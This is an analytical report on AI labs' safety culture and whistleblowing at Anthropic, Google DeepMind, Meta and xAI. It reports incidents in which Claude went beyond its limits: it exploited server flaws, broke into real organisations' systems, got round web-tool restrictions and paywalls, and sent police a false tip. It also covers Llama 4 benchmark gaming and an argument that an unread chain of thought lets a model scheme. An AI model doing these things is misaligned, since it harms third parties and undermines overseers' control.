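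Axios followed on 25 November with *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, in which Mills (2026) reported a consensus among "some employees" that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She attributed this to unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. She also mentioned an old product slide, made public through litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

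*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. He opposes letting AI govern, but distinguished that from letting it do a task such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

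Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his remarks in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Neither he nor the spokesperson denied that some employees hold the view Axios described. But "some employees" could mean five people or five hundred, and the Axios story relied on competitors' complaints. It also concerned what people think should happen one day, which is a poor guide to how carefully they test a model now.

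### Failures that Anthropic found and published

Anthropic supplied much of the new information. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described things Claude had done on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. It also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool.

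Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic notified the agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

Anthropic had published worse news about itself over the summer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was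 in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

The first search missed a fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

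When the victims of a break-in don't notice it, whether it is disclosed depends almost entirely on the lab. Suppose two labs each have four such break-ins. One searches its records and publishes what it finds, and the other never looks. An incident count would show four for the first lab and zero for the second, so the more careful lab would look worse.

The opposing view is that a company that reports on itself also chooses what outsiders see. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It said that some of them had asked for this and that it wanted to avoid exposing their weaknesses. Those reasons are sensible, but without the missing details outsiders cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the Philadelphia police, who received the false tip, called the two-month delay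 in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's first explanation of the break-ins was its most favourable. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model's own aims and judgement. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A company interested only in its image would not have issued this correction. Still, Anthropic's list of events is more trustworthy than its first account of why they happened.

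Outside testers provide a partial check on the list. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on its tests of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic did not get to decide whether the public heard about these results. The institute's rate can't be compared with Anthropic's, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

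These disclosures all concern what models did, and none reveals whether an engineer had warned about the misconfigured tests and been ignored. Self-disclosure can therefore greatly increase a lab's incident count while outsiders learn almost nothing about its safety culture.

### Worse conduct or more visibility?

The dates of the newly public events are the most useful evidence. An event from 2022 that becomes public in 2026 isn't evidence that the company got worse in 2026.

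| Event | When it happened | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's memo on the risk of catastrophe | 2022 | November 2026 | Court records found by the Washington Post |
| First of the four known break-ins | January 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR |
| Earliest of the other three break-ins | April 2026 | July 2026 | Anthropic's first search |
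| False police tip | July 2026 | October 2026 | Anthropic's own report |

Coxon's most startling claim was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told colleagues something close to that four years earlier in the memo, where he put the chance that AGI would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%.

The break-ins suggest the opposite, because all four happened in 2026. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and its wide scan included all the transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. If those transcripts go back to 2025, the lack of earlier cases suggests the problem was new. Claude had probably become able to do real damage through a once harmless gap, and the company's precautions had not kept up. Anthropic has conceded that checking the internet connections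 beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

By CARMA's count, Anthropic's share of press coverage had already quadrupled by the first half of 2026, before Coxon resigned. Lichtenberg compares the audiences for similar warnings. Sharma's letter drew about 1 million views in its first 48 hours, Jan Leike's 2024 post on leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million, and Coxon's warning drew more than 100 million within days. He suggests that a backlash against data centres had made the public receptive, and that repetition then made the warning seem more plausible. He points out that repetition can have this effect on true and false claims alike.

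A company with more staff has more people who might object, so a fair comparison would divide each year's public complaints by the number of employees. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, it will have to report its headcount annually, which should make this easier to calculate. The kind of person it hires may also have changed. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) describes Amodei as worried that new recruits were not there for the mission. Such recruits might leak more readily, or they might care less about safety and have less to say. Coxon seems to be an exception, since he was a new recruit who gave up his equity over safety.

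Most likely, visibility rose sharply and one kind of failure, losing control of models during testing, also got worse. It is still unknown whether Anthropic's managers listen to worried staff less than they did in 2024. Answering that would take someone who had worked there through both periods and was willing to describe particular decisions, and Coxon had seen only four months.

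## Google DeepMind and Meta: AI labs inside large companies

OpenAI and Anthropic do little besides AI, so almost any report about either company is a report about an AI lab. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI units belong to companies that make most of their money from advertising. A story about "Google" or "Meta" often concerns people who have never worked on a frontier model, so a reader can read many such stories without learning how the people who build the models treat safety.

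Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014, and DeepMind's founders later tried to separate it from Google. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) summarises the account in Sebastian Mallaby's book about the lab. Two of the founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards a separation, and lawyers and bankers pressed Google for three years to let the lab go, but Google refused. Unlike OpenAI's board crisis, this was a negotiation inside one corporation, and neither side had to announce the outcome.

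### What DeepMind's contracts restrict

In the UK, DeepMind uses noncompetes, which bar employees from joining a rival for a set time after leaving, and garden leave, a paid period in which departing employees do no work. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes breaks of six months to a year, with a full year of garden leave for some senior researchers. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now leads AI work at Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week "in despair" about the terms. He has an interest in the matter because Microsoft would like to hire some of these people. Google responded that its contracts match market standards and that it uses noncompetes selectively.

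These contracts explain little of DeepMind's silence, because a noncompete stops a researcher from taking a job at OpenAI but not from calling a journalist. Any effect on speech has to be indirect. Someone on garden leave is still on the payroll and still owes the company an employee's duties, and someone hoping for an early release has a reason to stay on good terms. That might delay criticism by a year, but it can't explain a decade with few insider accounts.

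Comparing departures in California and London gives a rough check on whether noncompetes keep people quiet, because California does not enforce them and the UK enforces reasonable ones. If they do, staff who left in California should speak much sooner than staff who left in London. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who worked in the San Francisco area, published a long essay within weeks of leaving in June 2026. But Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, spoke to the BBC in October, the same week she resigned. Two cases prove little, though Liguori's points to a different kind of clause.

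In *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese account of the BBC's report, 王 (2026) writes that Liguori said she may not, in principle, criticise Google for as long as she lives. She spoke anyway, reasoning that stating facts is not criticism. She also described colleagues who feared retaliation and felt watched. Google told the BBC that it has channels for raising concerns safely and strict policies against retaliation.

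A lifelong ban on criticism is a non-disparagement term, which restricts speech directly, unlike a noncompete. Other staff objected to their contracts in November. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) reports that some DeepMind employees oppose clauses that could silence them even after they leave. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* describes the freedom they want. It is still unclear how many people signed such terms, and from what year, so former employees' silence is as hard to interpret as it once was at OpenAI.

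Many people who leave DeepMind also stay in the industry. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites an analysis by the data firm Zeki of researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months. A quarter went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so noncompetes evidently did not keep them out of rival labs permanently. Researchers who join a rival may not want to quarrel publicly with their former employer, even if their old contract allows it.

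DeepMind has also made it harder for its researchers to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field.

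The publication rules matter for safety because they reduce what outsiders learn about models, but a scientific paper was never likely to reveal that a manager had ignored a warning. The story is also evidence that DeepMind's staff do talk to reporters, since it relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The AI Whistleblower Initiative's list of anonymous safety disclosures covers that month but has no DeepMind case. Its compilers may have seen the dispute as a matter of science or business. Counting suppressed findings about a model's weaknesses as a safety matter would raise DeepMind's total from zero to one.

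### What DeepMind's staff have talked about

The most detailed press investigation of the lab, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), appeared in August 2026, days after Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman. In it, three current employees and one former employee described a lab under strain. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Staff also complained that Hassabis was rarely seen and that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

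Google disputed much of this. A spokesperson said Hassabis was often in the London office, that DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that its teams were working on the weakness in coding. Google has since released several Gemini 4 models, one of which briefly led an independent ranking, so the complaints about falling behind quickly became outdated. Burnout and rushed deadlines can affect safety, but these sources were mostly explaining why Google was behind its competitors.

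Military work has produced far more named critics. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. About 600 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against the deal. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the deal's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" while still working there, and resigned in October. OpenAI, xAI and others signed similar agreements, so the protest at Google is not evidence that its contract was unusually bad.

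Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) is the best available evidence of how DeepMind's managers responded to an objection. Turner writes that he posted in an internal channel, calling on colleagues to resist the Pentagon's terms, and more than 125 of them reacted with a heart. About 250 people signed his petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. Senior managers told Turner not to worry because the leadership would never sign such a deal. He then wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight and sent it to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their junior colleagues looked at it, but the two senior staff never gave him an answer.

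Google signed a few weeks later. Turner (2026) gives a shorter version of the story in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He says he learned of the signing at 11:45 pm from a group on the messaging app Signal, and that Google never announced the deal internally. By his account, a DeepMind employee could argue with the company in front of hundreds of colleagues and reach the chief executive directly, yet get no reply on the substance. Staff also could not have warned the public about the signing, because nobody had told them about it.

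Turner is a committed opponent of the deal, and readers have only his side of these conversations. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he tells readers to weigh his descriptions of private exchanges accordingly, since they cannot check them. He also says he cut material that would have helped his case. Although he is DeepMind's most forthcoming former employee, he refused to speak to the media throughout the campaign, even off the record, so press coverage at the time lacked his account.

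The union campaign began in London soon after the deal. On 5 May staff asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. They wanted Google to restore its pledge against AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms, which it had dropped in February 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, gives the often-repeated figure of 98% support, which comes from a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, not of the wider staff.

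Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through the UK's conciliation service, which went badly. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report, describes an application on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order a ballot. A CWU officer said management had treated staff's concerns as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith. By 1 December, Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) described a vote among about 1,200 London staff as imminent, although Bot Mutiny puts the number eligible at about 1,000. A ballot would measure opinion among staff, including those who never speak to reporters, which is rare in this field.

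Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* describes a former engineer's claim in a UK employment tribunal for unfair dismissal, discrimination on grounds of belief and mistreatment of a whistleblower. The engineer, who has remained anonymous, had used internal forums, emails and flyers to criticise Google's sales to the Israeli military. Google's human resources staff allegedly discouraged such messages before the company dismissed the engineer. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that Google would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies.

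Foxglove's *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower*, a statement from the campaign group supporting the engineer, has much the same wording and quotations. The two reports are in effect one source giving the claimant's side, though they differ on whether the dismissal was in September or October 2025. Until the tribunal rules, this case should be marked as disputed in a list of retaliation cases, like Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI.

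Very little of this concerns catastrophic risk. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that Liguori left over current military contracts rather than fears of an AI apocalypse. Kirsch went somewhat further and told the BBC that Google's governance was inadequate for developing superintelligence safely. Turner makes the most specific argument, a technical one about a future deployment. Researchers look for deception partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Turner argues that on a classified network, no trained person would be reading it by default, so a model with bad aims could scheme more easily. None of these critics claims that DeepMind shortened a dangerous-capability test, or that managers overruled a safety team that wanted to delay Gemini.

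DeepMind may still have such disputes. Staff can object to a Pentagon contract without disclosing a secret because newspapers have already reported it, but describing a failed safety test would reveal confidential information. DeepMind's staff speak out most on roughly the subjects where doing so is legally safest, and they would probably do the same whether its safety work was excellent or poor. The two DeepMind signatures on the 2024 "right to warn" letter do not settle whether such disputes exist either.

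### Google's deleted chats

A future lawsuit about DeepMind might reveal less through discovery than Musk's did about OpenAI, because for years Google's internal chat system deleted many messages after 24 hours unless staff chose to keep them. Google left that choice to employees even when a lawsuit required it to preserve evidence.

Three federal judges have criticised Google in antitrust cases for failing to preserve messages. In games company Epic's case over Google's app store, Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had fallen "strikingly short" of its duty to preserve evidence. He later told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid leaving a paper trail. He imposed no sanction, because a sanction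 would not have changed his decision, but warned that Google might be less lucky next time. In the 2025 ruling on advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema criticised a "systemic disregard" of the rules on evidence and also found no need to decide on a sanction.

Google has said that it takes its duty to preserve documents seriously and has handed over millions of them. In 2023 it began automatically saving the chats of employees under a legal hold, an instruction to keep evidence for a case. The gap in saved chats is therefore likely to be worst for events before 2023 and for events that took place before anyone considered suing.

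The three judges ruled on cases about search, apps and advertising, not DeepMind, and they did not find that anyone at the lab had destroyed evidence about AI safety. The habit is also not unique to Google, since Ilya Sutskever sent his memo about Sam Altman as a disappearing email. But the rulings suggest that if a court case about Gemini one day produces few candid messages from its early years, the lack of messages will be weak evidence of whether staff raised objections.

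### Meta: many whistleblowers, few from its AI units

Some of the technology industry's best-known whistleblowers worked at Meta, but hardly any of them built AI models. Frances Haugen, a product manager, left in 2021 with tens of thousands of pages about Facebook and Instagram. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told the US Senate that Meta had suppressed evidence of harm to children in virtual reality. The same week, Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued Meta over alleged security failures. Meta disputed all these accounts and said the virtual-reality claims relied on selectively leaked documents.

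If these people are right, Meta's leaders have repeatedly discounted unwelcome findings about safety. That is a fair reason to scrutinize how they handle AI, since Mark Zuckerberg is in charge of that work too. But it is weak evidence about whether a Llama engineer can delay a release, since Haugen, for example, left more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

The internal chatbot rules that Reuters published in August 2025 come much closer. The document, more than 200 pages long, set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. It allowed the chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, produce some false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the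 document. A spokesperson called the examples about children erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

The document is strong evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Several departments had approved the rules, so they weren't just one careless author's work. But they covered what a consumer product could say, so they don't show how Meta tests whether a new model could help with dangerous tasks such as making biological weapons.

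More about the same products emerged in January 2026, when Reuters reported on internal documents from New Mexico's child-safety case against Meta. According to those documents, Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI companions after safety staff warned that the chatbots could engage in sexual conversation. Meta accused the state's attorney general of selecting documents to give a false impression. Such documents are the most useful kind of evidence for studying safety culture because they describe a specific warning and a specific decision. The public has them only because New Mexico was already suing over Facebook and Instagram, and a lab without a social network would not have faced that case.

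First-hand accounts of the people who train Meta's models are much scarcer. The fullest accounts concern Llama 4, a family of models that Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised a high score on LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. It had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The public version later ranked 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said Meta's interpretation of the site's policy did not match what it expected from developers.

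An anonymous post on a Chinese-language forum, supposedly by someone who had resigned from Meta, then claimed that managers had proposed mixing benchmark test questions into the model's training. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, called this untrue and said Meta would never do it. Nobody has established who wrote the post.

Yann LeCun, Meta's long-serving chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026, after leaving the company, that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. His account fits what LMArena found, but it does not confirm the anonymous claim about training on test questions, which is a separate form of cheating. LeCun was very senior, but he ran research in a different part of Meta from the team that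 built Llama 4, and he had left to start a company based on a rival approach to AI. His remark is good evidence that people at the top of Meta thought the benchmarks were misleading, but weaker evidence about who made which decisions.

In July 2025 The Information reported on an internal essay by Tijmen Blankevoort, a departing researcher who had worked on Llama. Blankevoort described a culture of fear that had spread through the AI organisation, and blamed it on constant performance reviews and layoffs. Such a culture may well affect whether people raise concerns, although the essay was mainly about morale and direction.

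Meta had by then created a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, whom it hired from the data company Scale AI. Several researchers left within weeks. One of them, Rishabh Agarwal, said publicly that he wanted to take a different kind of risk, and he made no complaint about safety. Meta called such departures normal during an intense period of recruiting. LeCun later described Wang as inexperienced in research. Outsiders can learn a fair amount from these accounts about the unit's pay, hiring and rivalries, but almost nothing about how it decides whether a model is safe to release.

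### The order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published the memoir *Careless People* in March 2025. Meta called it a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her in 2017 for poor performance and toxic behaviour. Meta then went to arbitration, a private alternative to court, over the non-disparagement term in her severance agreement. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta, but did not rule on whether the book was accurate.

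The penalty became widely known that September, when the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced paying $50,000 for every breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said she had entered the agreement voluntarily and had not had to pay anything under it. At that rate, twenty critical remarks could cost $1 million, which would deter most people even if they didn't expect Meta to collect.

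The order binds only Wynn-Williams, and her book is about politics and executives rather than AI models. It might still deter Meta's AI researchers who have signed similar agreements, because they now know that Meta is willing to enforce one eight years later. But the order has not silenced everyone. Wynn-Williams herself testified to the Senate in April 2025, the virtual-reality researchers followed in September, and LeCun gave his interview the next January. The book also sold very well, perhaps partly because Meta had tried to stop its promotion. The size of the deterrent is unknown, since nobody can count the people who decided against speaking.

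### Saying which part of the company a fact concerns

Anyone using this material to compare labs needs to specify whether each fact concerns the AI unit or the parent company, based on who made the decision and whose work it affected. The table makes this distinction for the main cases.

| Fact | Who decided or acted | Bearing on safety culture in the AI unit |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter publication rules | Google DeepMind | Direct, for openness about models' weaknesses |
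| Pentagon contract | Google | Partial, through how leaders answered DeepMind's staff |
| Deleted chats | Google staff in antitrust cases | Indirect, because later lawsuits may find less |
| Chatbot rules | Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff | Direct for consumer products, slight for catastrophic risk |
| Llama 4 scores | Meta's generative AI group | Direct, for honesty about results |
| Suppressed virtual-reality research (alleged) | Meta's virtual-reality business | Indirect, through shared leadership |
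| Wynn-Williams order | Meta | Indirect, as a possible deterrent |

Without the rule, the parent company's size distorts the comparison. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices after a change in the law. The story concerns Google's UK staff in general, but a hasty reader could easily count it as part of the DeepMind campaign because the offices include King's Cross, where DeepMind works. Similarly, a published safety grade for "Meta" may be partly based on Instagram.

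Separating a parent company's conduct from its AI lab's can also wrongly excuse the lab. Google signed the Pentagon contract, but Hassabis co-wrote the February 2025 post that removed the ban on weapons work from Google's AI principles, so DeepMind's leadership shares responsibility for that change. Zuckerberg runs all of Meta, but his alleged decision about AI companions was still about AI. When a parent company's executives can overrule the lab's safety staff, assessments of both the company and the lab should include those executives' conduct.

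The boundary between DeepMind and the rest of Google is also moving. Since August 2026 Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs DeepMind day to day, has reported to Google's chief executive without holding the title of chief executive. Some of the engineers who spoke to Fortune saw this as Google absorbing the lab, which Google denies. If the engineers are right, by 2027 Google will increasingly make the kinds of decisions that DeepMind made in 2024, so a fair comparison will have to record the date of each decision as well as the unit that made it.

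## xAI: few accounts, and severe ones

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. The few insider accounts of the company consist of some leaks from ordinary staff, remarks by two anonymous former employees, and one lawsuit. Their accusations are harsher than most of those against OpenAI. OpenAI's critics mainly complain that it rushed its safety work or gave it lower priority than its products, whereas one person who left xAI said the company did no safety work at all.

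### The Skippy leak

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on internal documents and messages about "Project Skippy". For the project, xAI had asked more than 200 employees to film themselves talking to one another so that its chatbot, Grok, could learn to interpret facial expressions. The engineer in charge told them that their faces would never appear in a product. But the consent form gave xAI permanent rights to use their likeness, even commercially. Some staff refused to take part. xAI did not respond to Business Insider.

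The documents make this one of the better-supported stories about xAI, but it concerns staff privacy, and a company could be careless about that and still test its models well. A second Business Insider story, published that September, was more relevant to product safety. The outlet interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and 12 said they had come across sexually explicit material in their work, including users' requests for sexual images of children. The workers who review Grok's output were well placed to see such requests, but not to know what managers decided to do about them.

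### Half the founders leave

On 9 and 10 February 2026 Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba became the fifth and sixth of xAI's 12 founders to leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that at least six other researchers left within a few weeks. Ba's departure matters most here because he had led the company's research and safety efforts.

These exits are hard to interpret, and none of the following explanations refers to safety. Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team". Of the founders who had left earlier, one cited his health, one started an investment firm and one joined OpenAI. Money may also have played a part. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns and frustration* points out that several people who left were using proceeds from xAI's merger with SpaceX to start companies. Musk said that a reorganisation had "unfortunately required parting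 ways with some people". When another senior figure, Toby Pohlen, left weeks after taking over a major project, Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had told staff some people are better suited to a company's early stages.

Two former employees discussed safety anonymously with The Verge that month. Tangermann, in *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company’s Carelessness*, quotes one calling safety a "dead org at xAI". The other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. Musk did not answer either charge in his remarks about the reorganisation.

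Both sources had recently left xAI, but the published quotations do not show what their jobs were. A safety researcher would know whether anyone tested Grok for dangerous abilities, while an engineer on another team might know only that nobody talked about such tests. Both sources also complained that xAI kept copying its competitors.

"Zero" is probably an exaggeration. xAI's August 2025 model card for Grok 4, which describes the model's testing and safeguards, lists filters meant to block requests about biological and chemical weapons. But xAI may have had fewer people to do such work by the time these two left. CNN reported in January 2026 that three employees who had worked on safety had announced their departures.

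### Devin Kim's allegations

By far the most detailed account comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built the internal tools that staff used to collect training data and evaluate Grok, and he moved to the safety team full time in July 2025. He sued xAI and SpaceX in California on 9 June 2026, alleging that his supervisor, Ba, had fired him for raising concerns. His lawyers' filing, *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026), is unusually easy to check because it gives dates and names for most of its claims.

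| Date | What Kim alleges | Who or what could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | He complained that safety had too few resources | Ba, and xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks |
| January 2025 | He warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks |
| July 2025 | He proposed stricter biological-risk tests and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
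| August 2025 | He sent the legal department a report on Grok's racial bias | The report itself |
| August 2025 | Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid tests that EU rules required | Musk, who allegedly had to intervene |
| 12 September 2025 | He updated Musk on the bias project | Musk |
| 15 September 2025 | Ba dismissed him shortly before a planned presentation to xAI's leaders | Hendrycks, who joined part of the meeting by phone |

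Kim's complaint cites many witnesses, which would be unwise if the story were invented. But it is still one side's case, written by lawyers seeking damages for him, including for unvested equity. Hendrycks, the most useful witness, is not fully independent, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that made Kim its president the week before the lawsuit. Hendrycks could still give first-hand evidence about the phone call in which he allegedly told Ba that there was no basis for the dismissal.

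Kim and The Verge's sources agree that xAI neglected safety but disagree about who was responsible. Kim alleges that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored him, while the second of The Verge's sources blamed Musk. Both could be partly right, since an owner can ask for tests and also push for a less restrained chatbot. Kim himself alleges that Musk wanted Grok to reject anything "woke", and that clumsy instructions to correct a supposed bias led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025. Until someone produces the messages between Musk and Ba, it is safer to attribute the neglect to xAI's leadership than to either man.

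The dates of the remarks Kim attributes to Ba also matter. Kim alleges that Ba said "AI will kill us all anyway" in about autumn 2024, before he became Kim's supervisor, and that he called AI safety "useless" when Kim and others raised concerns. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), a report of Kim's later testimony, combines the two remarks into one. The combined version sounds like a reply to a specific warning about weapons, which is worse than a gloomy comment made months earlier.

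### The company's reply

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. The company faced questions in public only because New York's city council forced it to.

The council had invited five AI companies to a safety hearing on 5 October. Stan (2026), in *'These firms owe it to the public'*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath, and that the council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, the current name of the merged company's AI business. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had never used her subpoena power before, according to Tissera (2026) in *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI*. The company still missed the hearing. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on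 AI safety* (2026) reports that it appeared at a second one on 16 October.

Kim also testified there that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training in his time, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. If that is right, it helps explain why there are so few insider accounts. Very few people could have described a dispute over safety training, while more than 200 could have leaked the Skippy documents. Kim's allegation that "most of the safety team" left after his dismissal might then refer to two or three people.

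The company's witness, government relations manager Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified that she did not know about Kim's dismissal or his allegations. Menin told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid had lied under oath, but Kang reports no evidence for this. SpaceX did not own xAI when Kim lost his job, so a SpaceX manager might not have known about it then. It is harder to understand why the company would send someone who had not learned about a four-month-old lawsuit on the subject of the hearing. She neither confirmed nor denied that Ba dismissed Kim for speaking up.

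Neither Kang nor BKReader mentions a ruling in the case or a formal answer from the company. A list of retaliation cases should therefore mark Kim's as an unproven allegation that the company has not substantively answered in public. In Ryan Beiermeister's case, by contrast, OpenAI publicly gave another reason for the dismissal.

### Nine months out of view

Kim sued 267 days after the alleged dismissal. During that time xAI lost at least three of its founders, joined SpaceX and went through an international scandal over Grok's images, and people writing about these events had no public record of his case. When Ba left in February, outsiders saw a founder's friendly goodbye and did not know that an engineer would soon accuse him of dismissing a colleague over safety. A comparison of labs made that month would have missed the most serious claim about how xAI treats staff who object. The first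 of Kim's alleged warnings came 18 months before the lawsuit, so the warnings had been out of public view even longer than the dismissal.

A delay like this can distort a comparison even when every case eventually becomes public. Suppose two labs each dismiss four people a year for raising concerns, one in the middle of each quarter. Lab A's cases become public immediately and Lab B's after nine months. At the end of the year, an observer would count four cases at Lab A and only one at Lab B. An observer who recounted the following September would find all four of Lab B's cases from that year, but publishers usually don't revise a ranking once it is out.

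Nobody has explained publicly why Kim waited. On the night of his dismissal he asked Musk for his job back and, he alleges, got no answer. He may have stayed quiet at first because he hoped to return. By June he had a new job, and he sued three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. That timing gave him more leverage, which is a reason to look closely at his motives but does not make the earlier events any less likely.

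Counts of insider disclosures may continue to miss Kim's case even though it is now public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's list covers the month of the dismissal, but it is a list of anonymous disclosures, and Kim used his name. A count based on that list alone would include The Verge's unnamed sources but omit Kim, who gave the most checkable account.

### What outsiders could see for themselves

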